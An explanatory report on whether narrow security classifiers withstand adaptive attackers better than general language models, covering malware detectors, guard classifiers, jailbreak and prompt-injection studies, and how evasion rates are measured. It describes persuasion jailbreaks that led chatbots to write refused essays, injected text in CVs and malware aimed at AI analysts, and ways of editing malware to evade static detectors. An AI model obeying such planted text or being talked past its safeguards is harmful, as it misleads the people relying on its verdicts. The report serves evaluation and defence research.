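# Are narrow security classifiers more robust to adaptive attackers than general AI models?

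## What is claimed for narrow classifiers, and why

A narrow classifier is a machine-learning model trained to give one kind of verdict on one kind of input, such as "malicious" or "benign" for a computer file. Spam filters, malware detectors and many network alarms are examples. A general model is a large language model (LLM), like those behind chatbots, that follows open-ended instructions across many tasks. Attackers try to make both kinds give wrong answers. Because users have repeatedly bypassed general models' safeguards through conversation, many people expect a model built for a single security task to be harder to manipulate. That expectation combines several claims, and the people who make them often mean different things by "narrow".

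### A detector that scores and a chatbot that converses

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a common type of malware detector. They trained it on 2,626,000 files, half of them malicious, and based the labels on results from about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and as benign if none did; the researchers discarded the unclear cases. Software then converted each file into up to 2,568 numbers, called features, which record details such as the file's size, the entries in its header and the presence of certain strings of text. The detector uses these features in 500 decision trees, built in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

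The detector gives each new file a score, and any file that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in a test set from the following twelve weeks. That set held 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, so the detector missed roughly 16,700 malicious files and raised roughly 3,000 false alarms. An attacker who wants to get a malicious file past the detector has to change it until its score falls below the threshold. This is called evasion, and the evasion rate is the share of malicious items that get through.

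Attackers can often get past a chatbot's safeguards by arguing with it, which is impossible with such a detector. An input that gets a general model to give help its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on essays that leading chatbots refuse to write when a user asks directly, such as a denial of climate science. A second model pressed the chatbot for each essay over five turns of conversation. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played both parts, the essay appeared in 39 of 60 conversations. It appeared in all ten conversations about creationism and none of the ten about Holocaust denial. The count is generous because it includes essays that were framed as fiction or carried a disclaimer, but the attacking model had only a short brief and came up with much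 of the pressure itself.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without speaking to the model, by placing text meant to redirect the model or change its verdict in material that the model will read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Malware writers have tried the same thing. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program containing text that told any AI reader to report no malware. The text failed against both of the OpenAI models on which the company tried it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a piece of Mac malware with 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI analyst abandon its work. SentinelLABS reported no instance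 of the messages working, but the scanning engines on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past dozens of antivirus products, had not flagged the file.

A model's robustness depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence, usually with feedback from it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that 0.0% of static attacks and 8.0% of adaptive attacks on one benchmark succeeded when its detector guarded an AI agent at a threshold of 0.5. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that tests against fixed attacks make a robust defence look "deceptively easy" to build, and criticises most work on jailbreaks and prompt injection for no longer using strong adaptive attacks. Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows about the model.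 A white-box attacker can see inside it, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

### Five meanings of "narrow"

A model can be narrow because it has only one task or because it accepts only a restricted input format, which is a much stronger limit. The malware detector above reads a fixed list of numbers, so a persuasive sentence buried in a file affects it only by changing those numbers. A prompt injection detector also has only one task, but it must accept anything a person can write.

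A classifier can instead be narrow in its training data. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to screen prompts and responses in finance, medicine and law, arguing that existing screening models learn mostly from general conversation and do not cover specialist jargon. Some people use "narrow" to mean small, which makes a model cheap to run and fast. Others mean that the model can output only a label or a score, so it cannot write dangerous instructions or send an email, whatever its input.

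These properties do not always occur together, most visibly in guard classifiers, which are narrow classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a general model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes them as a primary defence for LLMs used by the public. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Meta's guard classifiers with LLM judges, which are general models prompted to act as classifiers. One of the two, Llama Guard 3, is a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. The other, Prompt Guard 2, is about ninety times smaller even in its larger version.

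| System | One task? | Input | Training data | Size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector of Joyce and colleagues | Yes | Up to 2,568 numbers per file | Labelled files | 500 decision trees | Score |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Yes | Any text | Specialised in injections and jailbreaks | 22 or 86 million parameters | Label |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | Any text | Broad text, then labelled conversations | 8 billion parameters | Label |
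| LLM judge, such as GPT-6 Astra | No | Any text | Broad text | Very large | Written answer |

The distinction in the last column is not strict, because a general model can also produce output in the form a classifier does. For example, OpenAI's documentation for its guardrail software shows a jailbreak check that returns a confidence of 0.85, a threshold of 0.7 and a written reason. Jev, a commercial product that Li and colleagues also tested, has a classifier's narrow output because it returns only probabilities, but its task is not narrow, since each customer decides what questions it answers.

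Sources disagree about whether Llama Guard is a narrow classifier. Li and colleagues class it as a purpose-built classifier. *Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025), published by Protect AI, a company that sells small specialised detectors, includes it among the single large models it criticises. A poor result for Llama Guard can therefore be used as evidence either for or against narrow classifiers.

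### Four claims inside "more robust"

The simplest claim is that fewer attacks succeed. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked items that get through.

Another claim is that a successful attack on a narrow classifier takes more work. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of this on an early version of the company's guard classifiers: 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. To count, it had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Such a test measures robustness by the amount of skilled labour an attack takes. But the quick, cheap verdicts that make a small model attractive to its owner can also help an attacker, by allowing more tries per hour. Li and colleagues found that an automated adaptive search ran about eight times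 faster against Jev than against an LLM judge, because Jev answers sooner.

A third version of the claim is that a narrow classifier does less harm when it fails. A general model connected to tools can do real damage once someone redirects it, and David C puts the limit at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A classifier that errs only gives a wrong label, but the resulting damage depends on what the classifier protects. If a malware detector passes a file that then steals every password on a machine, the detector's narrow output has not limited the harm.

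The remaining claim is about repair, and the vendors disagree on it. Protect AI says that small models can be retrained quickly against a new threat, much as antivirus products receive updates, and that engineers can fix or reload one without disturbing the rest. F5 sells LLM-driven guardrails, and its *Classifier-based vs. LLM-driven guardrails* (2026) says that retraining and relabelling cause the delay, while an LLM can follow a policy rewritten in ordinary language as it runs. Each company is describing its own product at its best. Both accounts could be true, since retraining suits a known attack with plenty of examples and rewriting a prompt suits a change of policy.

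### Why people expect narrow models to hold

The oldest argument is that a classifier with a smaller job has fewer ways to go wrong. Stanford lecture slides on network intrusion detection include "Reduce the system's scope" in their advice to designers, and cite a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson on the difficulties of using machine learning for that purpose. The advice predates chatbots by more than a decade. Its aim is to make a detector workable, which is more modest than making it safe from an attacker who studies it.

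A newer argument for narrow classifiers is that they have no instructions to obey. David C explains that a database can keep commands separate from stored data, but an LLM only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary between what its operator asked and what a stranger wrote. David C thinks the problem may never have a complete fix. TypeSafe AI applies the argument to Jev, which it sells. According to its documentation, Jev classifies a command to ignore its instructions as a jailbreak attempt and does not carry it out. When Li and colleagues tried telling each system to ignore its question, on the task of screening harmful requests, the tactic failed against Jev, but it also failed against all five LLM judges. TypeSafe also concedes, without giving numbers, that adversarial content can shift Jev's answers. Even if a classifier has no instructions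 to follow, an attacker can still use the older method of making a bad item look like a good one.

The academic case for narrow classifiers is that their errors are easier to define and their attackers are more limited. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier's mistake is easy to define, such as calling a spam message safe, whereas "harmful" text has no formal definition. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) likewise finds no generally accepted standard for deciding when a jailbreak has succeeded, since answers range from refusal through partial help to full compliance. Researchers studying image classifiers could also limit the attacker to tiny changes in a picture, whereas almost any text might serve as a jailbreak. Attackers in security face limits too, because altered malware still has to run and a phishing email still has to persuade its reader.

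Rando and colleagues argue that LLM security is harder to define, solve and evaluate than a set of older problems that are themselves unsolved, including the artificial one of resisting tiny changes to an image. They do not conclude that narrow classifiers are secure. A clearly defined error even helps the attacker, because software with a precise target and access to the model's internals can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. Rando and colleagues report that this automated search found better attacks than people did against image classifiers, but that people still found better attacks against LLMs. Errors are also clear partly because of how researchers prepare their data. Joyce and colleagues got clean labels partly by discarding every file on which the antivirus products gave no clear answer.

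Rando and colleagues describe an argument in favor of general models but don't accept it. According to this argument, a chatbot should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the context, and a flat prohibition might be easier to enforce than correct labels on every possible input. They respond that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including through its replies to a series of innocent-looking questions.

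### Why others expect them to fail

The main objection is that a narrow classifier may learn little more than the surface features of its training examples. *SoK* (2025), a study of AI systems that work with program code, found that specialised models could outdo LLMs at detecting security flaws. However, superficial changes to the code consistently misled the models, which suggests they relied on surface cues. The study also found that accuracy on ordinary inputs did not predict robustness.

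Unfamiliar inputs are a related weakness. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, and tested their detector on these together with the usual harmless files. Their preferred performance measure, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall occurred because the measure drops when malware is rarer, and malware made up only about 2% of this test, compared with half of the ordinary one. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the mix, fell from 0.997 to 0.954, meaning that about fifteen times as many pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Nobody had designed these files to evade this detector, so the result shows the effect of difficult malware and is weak evidence about adaptive attackers.

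F5 bases its sales argument on the same weakness. In a company article, one of its product marketing managers writes that classifiers depend on past examples, struggle with new phrasing and cannot reason about intent. The article also grants that classifiers work well within their intended scope and recommends combining them with general models. Protect AI reports a test in which its preferred type of small model scored 0.97 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 0.81 for an LLM with only 1.5 billion parameters. Protect AI chose that LLM as a realistic size for fast, cheap screening, and accepts that models above 70 billion parameters may handle diverse threats better. Neither company reports results against an adaptive attacker.

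Guard classifiers also have the difficulty of predicting how another model will interpret a text. A researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* attributes this difficulty to training data. The guard has usually been trained on a small curated collection and the LLM behind it on a far broader one, so the LLM may be able to interpret disguised text that the guard cannot. On this view, the guard's narrowness is the weakness, and the guard would need to be nearly as broad as the LLM to overcome it.

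*GuardNet* (2026), which combines several small neural networks to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, starts from the hypothesis that robustness depends more on the variety of attacks in the training examples, and on a well-chosen threshold, than on a model's size or design. If that is right, a small model trained on a wide variety of attacks could be more robust than a large one trained on few, and knowing that a classifier is narrow would tell a buyer little about its robustness.

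## How evasion is measured and when two rates can be compared

Claims about robustness usually rest on an attack success rate, but the same detector can produce very different rates in different tests. The rate depends on what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets, which changes the rules allow, where the operator sets the threshold, which items are counted in the denominator and who decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

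### What the attacker knows and may change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker may not know that a detector exists, may know how its owner trained it but not have the trained model, or may know everything about it, including its parameters. *The Attacker Moves Second* also separates black-box attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its final answer. Scores help the attacker because they show whether a change that failed to evade detection still came closer to doing so.

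White-box and black-box evasion rates can differ for reasons other than what the attacker knows. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. The white-box attack got every test file past the undefended detector, while the black-box attack, which could see scores, succeeded on 13%. But the white-box attacker could alter the image directly. This is a feature-space attack, which changes the numbers that represent an item, and the altered numbers may not match any program that could exist. The black-box attacker had to alter real programs, keep them working and add no more than 5% to their size, which makes it a problem-space attack. The 13% is therefore much closer to what a malware writer could achieve, and the gap between the two rates does not measure how much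 inside knowledge helps.

Evasion rates also depend on how much the attacker may change each file. One version of the detector, hardened by training on attacked examples, let through 3.2% of files when the white-box attacker could shift each pixel by 2/255 of the brightness range, and 75.9% when the limit was 8/255. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) counts an attack only if it changes at most *k* of a file's features.

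The setting in which a general model works can have an equally large effect. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Which items count

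Malware researchers commonly attack only the files that the detector caught beforehand. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, defines its attack success rate in this way. To find how much malware the detector still catches, a reader also needs the clean detection rate, the share it catches when nobody has altered the files:

detection under attack = clean detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

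Suppose a detector catches 700 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker then gets 35 of those 700 past it. The attack success rate is 35/700, or 5%, and the detector still catches 665 of the 1,000 files, or 66.5%. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) instead divides by all the files submitted to the detector. The rate would then be 3.5% if only the 35 files count as evasions, or 33.5% if the 300 files the detector missed from the start also count.

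A low attack success rate can therefore belong to a poor detector. Li, Akil and Bertino hardened their detector against the black-box attack in two ways:

| Version | Attack success rate | Clean detection rate | Approximate detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| Hardened on recent malware only | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| Hardened on older and recent malware | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

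The last version has the lowest attack success rate but catches by far the least malware. The final column is approximate because the researchers attacked only files that all nine versions in their study had detected. This tests every version on the same files but over-represents files that are easy to detect, so the figures for the first two versions are probably somewhat too high.

Jailbreak studies usually calculate the success rate over all the harmful requests they try, including any that the model would have answered without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that Vicuna, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 24% of plain requests by one of their measures. Such answers raise the jailbreak rate, whereas evasion rates usually exclude malware that the detector misses without an attack. If Li, Akil and Bertino had counted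 that malware as successful evasions, the rate for their undefended detector would have been about 39% instead of 13%.

### One try or many

If every try has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of failing 50 times in a row. An attacker who tries it 50 times therefore has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

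Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect behind a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the best, while the older one generated only one. With 392 tries, a method that succeeds on 1% of tries would score 98%. The researchers then sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier comparison scored 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

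Real tries are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps submitting near-copies of a failed attack does worse. A malware detector with fixed settings will classify an identical file the same way every time, but a chatbot's replies are usually partly random, so even an unchanged request can eventually get through.

Items also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2% per try, but after 50 tries the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of the requests, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that show a similar pattern for an older Anthropic model. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63%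 with 100. From the one-try rate, the formula would predict 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern with data from 159 harmful requests put to several leading models of the time. For any single request, success rose with the number of tries, *k*, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over all requests rose more slowly because a few requests very rarely succeeded. Llama 3 8B did not show this slowdown because every request eventually succeeded against it. Where the slowdown occurred, the average approximately followed −log(average success) = *ak*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that still fail. If *b* were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many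 tries.

An evasion rate at one try can't simply be converted into a rate at 100, so a fair comparison needs both systems tested at the same number of tries. It also helps to know how much effort each try takes, since an attack that takes hours is a different threat from one that takes minutes. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports the average number of queries the attacker needed, and *PhantomCall* reports how quickly its attack produces evasive files.

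### Buying robustness with false alarms

An operator can make a detector look more robust by lowering its threshold. The attacker then has to push a file's score further down to evade it, but the detector also raises more false alarms. A detector that flags every file has an evasion rate of zero but is useless, because it also flags every benign file.

Li, Akil and Bertino measured this trade-off at three threshold settings. Against one of their hardened versions, the weaker white-box attack succeeded on average 40% of the time when the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. An organisation that scans a million harmless files a day would get 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 false alarms a day at those settings. Moving from the first setting to the last cuts the attacker's success by a little more than half but quadruples the false alarms. Where real attacks are rare,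 even the lowest of these rates could produce far more false alarms than genuine ones.

The test files differed across the three settings. Lowering the threshold added files that the detectors had recognised less confidently, and these should have been easier to push below the threshold. The attack success rate fell anyway, so the threshold's effect was probably slightly larger than the measured drop. Two evasion rates are comparable only if both detectors have similar false positive rates, and a robustness claim that doesn't report a false positive rate is hard to interpret.

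### Who decides that an attack succeeded

In a malware test, the detector's score shows whether a file evaded detection, but not whether the altered file still does anything malicious. An attack could reach a high evasion rate by breaking the malware, so *PhantomCall* also reports the share of successful evasions that preserve the original behaviour.

Jailbreak researchers face a harder version of this problem, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One kind translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a larger language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Translation thus fell from first to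 last among the eight attacks. In a review of 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Neither of the study's two more sophisticated judges was consistently stricter. When attacks wrapped the request in a fictional scenario, a classifier trained on human preferences counted none of them as successful, while the LLM judge counted 37.3%. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change the measured success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues did not validate either judge against independent labels, so we don't know which was right.

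Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give a worked example with two chatbots that attackers can each break exactly half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. On the first chatbot, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge makes equally many errors on both chatbots, but its errors lower the first one's measured rate and raise the second's. Such errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

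The test items also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine has not necessarily failed. Malware researchers have labelling problems too, but they can leave out doubtful files, as Joyce and colleagues did.

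### How adaptive tests overturned published defences

Much of this caution comes from research on image classifiers, where defences repeatedly passed their inventors' tests and then failed against attackers who studied them. These attackers used adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they examined for detecting altered images. Two of the methods trained a neural network as the detector, and on handwritten digits they caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked with full knowledge of the detectors, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than before. On small colour photographs, the detectors did badly even against an unaware attacker, wrongly flagging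 40% of normal images when they caught 70% of altered ones.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Such attacks rely on gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the defences made these calculations fail or mislead, which blocked the standard attack software without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers got around this obstruction and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They kept to the limits that each defence's inventors had set, so the failures could not be attributed to a stronger attacker. The other two defences used models trained on attacked images, and one of them still classified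 47% of images correctly under attack, consistent with its inventors' claims.

Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Not every defence failed completely; for one detector with a false positive rate of 5%, a better attack cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. The label "adaptive" is therefore little guide to how good a test was. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does.

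Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since each has to fit its target. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, later tested whether AI agents could automate them. An agent built on one language model broke 13% of real published defences and 75% of simplified, homework-style ones. An agent built on another model broke 21% and 54%. These figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

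### Why language models are harder to test

The same pattern has since recurred with twelve defences for language models, although *The Attacker Moves Second* cautions that their rates are not comparable, because each test largely followed the procedure in the defence's original paper. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are hard to test partly because harm has no formal definition and a jailbreak can be almost any text. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. It is also unclear which inputs should count, since asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

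An attack that fools the model may also fool the LLM judge and be counted as a failed attack. If a defence uses the same judge internally to block answers, it would score as perfectly safe regardless of what the judge missed. False alarms matter too, because a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless. They are harder to count for a chatbot, since no single test set covers all its legitimate uses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

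Developers have not settled on a common measure for reporting prompt injection results. VentureBeat compared the documents that accompanied several 2026 models and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

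Rando and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that evaluation has become harder only because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. This view is somewhat persuasive for malware. Real malware writers can change a file however they like as long as it still works, so a study that lets attackers change only a few features gets a clear measurement partly by leaving out attacks that real malware writers could use.

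The usual differences between malware and jailbreak studies can bias a comparison of their evasion rates in either direction. White-box access and direct changes to features can make a malware detector look weaker than it would be in use, while limits on changes can make it look stronger. Unlimited text, many tries and lenient judges raise jailbreak rates.

| Condition | Typical malware study | Typical jailbreak study |
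|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the detector, or access to its scores | Often only the written answers; full access for some open models |
| Tries | An automated search on each file, often guided by scores | From one answer per request to several hundred |
| Permitted changes | A limited change to features, or edits to a file that must still work | Almost any text |
| Threshold | Set for a stated false positive rate, such as 1% | Usually none; refusals of harmless requests need a separate test |
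| Denominator | Malicious files caught before the attack, or sometimes all files | All harmful requests, including any the model would answer anyway |
| Who decides | The detector's score, ideally with a check that the file still works | A list of refusal phrases, a classifier, an LLM judge or a person |
| System under test | A fixed model that the researchers hold | An open model, or a commercial service that may change without notice |

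## Malware detectors and files that must keep working

A static malware detector examines a program file without running it, so it can stop malware before it runs. Dynamic analysis, or behavioural analysis, runs the program in an isolated environment and records its actions. Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that no static method can classify every possible program correctly. A static detector therefore relies on signs that usually accompany malware, and an attacker tries to remove or outweigh those signs without breaking the program.

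### From file to verdict

EMBER is a public dataset covering 1.1 million Windows files, and also the name of the detector that Anderson and Roth trained on it. Joyce and colleagues' detector is its successor. EMBER's software records eight groups of features for each file. Five describe the file's structure: general facts such as size, the header entries, the functions it uses from other software, the functions it provides to other software, and details of its sections, the blocks that hold its code and data. The other three summarise its raw contents: counts of each byte value, a measure of how disordered different parts of the file are, and statistics about any readable text.

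A program can import any number of functions, but the detector takes a list of fixed length, so the software assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots by name. Different names may share a slot. The software represents the whole file as 2,351 numbers, which 100 decision trees convert into a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.871, the detector caught 92.99% of the malware in its test set at a false positive rate below 0.1%.

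The other standard design is a neural network that reads the file's bytes directly, with no features chosen by experts. The best-known example is MalConv, introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017). It reads up to about two million bytes, represents each byte as a short list of learned numbers, and applies 128 pattern-matching filters to successive 500-byte blocks. It then keeps only each filter's strongest response and combines those responses into a score, so a pattern counts equally wherever it occurs in the file. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order without changing what the program does.

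Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their dataset. It did about as well as the decision trees, catching 92.2% of the malware at the same false positive rate, but it took ten days to train and had roughly a million parameters, while the trees had fewer than 10,000. Both detection rates come from a test set that Anderson and Roth call relatively "easy", because more than 40 antivirus products had flagged each malicious file in it.

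A malware detector can also achieve high accuracy by relying on features unrelated to whether a file is harmful. Many researchers have taken their harmless examples from a clean installation of Windows. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than benign files, and did badly on files from other sources.

### Turning a wanted change into a working file

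An attacker who knows which features lower a detector's score still has to produce a file with those features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is hard. Let *z* be a program and φ(*z*) its features. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the detector classify φ(*z*) + δ as benign. For software, φ usually can't be inverted, because many files share the same features and some lists of numbers match no file. φ also has no gradient, so the calculations that work against image classifiers can't show directly which edit to a file would lower its score.

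Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints on a problem-space attack, which has to produce a real file:

| Constraint | What it means for a program |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make only certain kinds of edit, perhaps only additions |
| Preserved semantics | The altered program must still do what the original did |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the program must find it realistic |
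| Robustness to preprocessing | The changes must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of redundant code |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to check the second constraint with tests. A person may need to judge plausibility.

Meeting these constraints changes features that the attacker never meant to touch. Suppose an attacker wants to add a function call that is common in harmless apps. The call needs valid inputs and supporting code, which bring features of their own. The altered file *z*′ therefore has the features

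φ(*z*′) = φ(*z*) + δ + η

where η stands for these side effects. They can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack also exists within the limits that real files impose. A detector that withstands every such feature-space attack therefore also withstands every problem-space attack. A successful feature-space attack, however, guarantees a working malicious file only if the attacker can produce every permitted change in features through some valid edit. This condition holds for image pixels but rarely for programs.

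The need to keep apps working did not protect the Android detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked. The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. DREBIN, a simple and widely used detector, records whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses. Before the attack, it caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps, and a hardened version, which spreads its reliance over more features, caught 4,108. The attack added material from harmless apps and left the malicious code unchanged. Every altered app that the researchers' software could build evaded the detector it targeted, usually after less than 100 seconds of editing.

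The 100% figure excludes apps on which the software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues also checked only that the altered apps would install and start, and relied on their editing method to preserve everything else. The hardened detector did force the attacker to change more features, but the altered apps still looked about as ordinary, by measures such as size, as those that evaded the standard detector. Counting changed features therefore made the hardened detector look more robust than it was. It also missed 31% of the malware before anyone attacked it.

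### Why the constraint leaves so much room

Malware has to keep its behaviour, but much of what a static detector measures has little to do with behaviour. A program file contains dates, section names, debugging information and unused gaps, and can carry extra data that never gets used. Changing this material can alter the file's size, byte counts and text statistics without affecting how the program runs, and all three are EMBER features. MalConv has the same weakness. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study which found that MalConv based its verdicts partly on a header that Windows programs keep for compatibility with DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Changing only that header got more than 86% of the malware past MalConv.

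Edits that shouldn't affect how a program runs can still break it. Kozák and colleagues tested this on 100 harmless programs rather than on malware, which sometimes behaves differently when it detects a test environment. They made one edit at a time, ran each program three times before and three times after, and counted it as intact if at least two of three records of its behaviour matched. When the edit was adding a section, one editing tool left 4 of the 100 programs intact and another left 98. For another kind of edit, even the best tool broke 34.

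Attacks often combine many edits, so small failure rates can add up. If each edit had a 98% chance of leaving a program intact, and the chances were independent, ten edits would leave about 82% of programs intact (0.98^10). Real failures probably cluster in fragile files, which would make the loss smaller. If a study never ran the altered files, its evasion rate is an upper limit on the share that evade detection and still work.

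### The 2026 results on Windows and Linux

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports the largest recent test. They ran five attack programs in six configurations on two collections of Windows malware, one labelled by family and the other by type, such as spyware. They kept at most one altered version of each file, generally the one with the lowest EMBER score. Three configurations used EMBER's verdicts or scores to guide their edits, so the test included adaptive attacks.

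| | Labelled by family | Labelled by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Caught by EMBER before the attack | 18,750 (42%) | 25,204 (73%) |
| Of those, evaded EMBER after alteration | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
| Of those, still caught | 309 | 1,965 |
| Altered files in the published dataset | 44,347 | 33,596 |

The evasion rates exclude malware that EMBER missed before any alteration, which was more than half of the family collection. If an attacker had altered only the files that EMBER originally detected, EMBER would have caught 309 of the 44,607 files in that collection, or 0.7%. In the type collection, it would have caught 5.7%. Alteration also made 3,001 files detectable that EMBER had originally missed in the family collection, almost all of them after edits by a program aimed at a different classifier.

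These rates use the best result from several attacks on each file, so they should be higher than any single attack's rate. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked. Some of the attacks also greatly enlarged the files, and one attack program made files in the type collection more than ten times larger on average.

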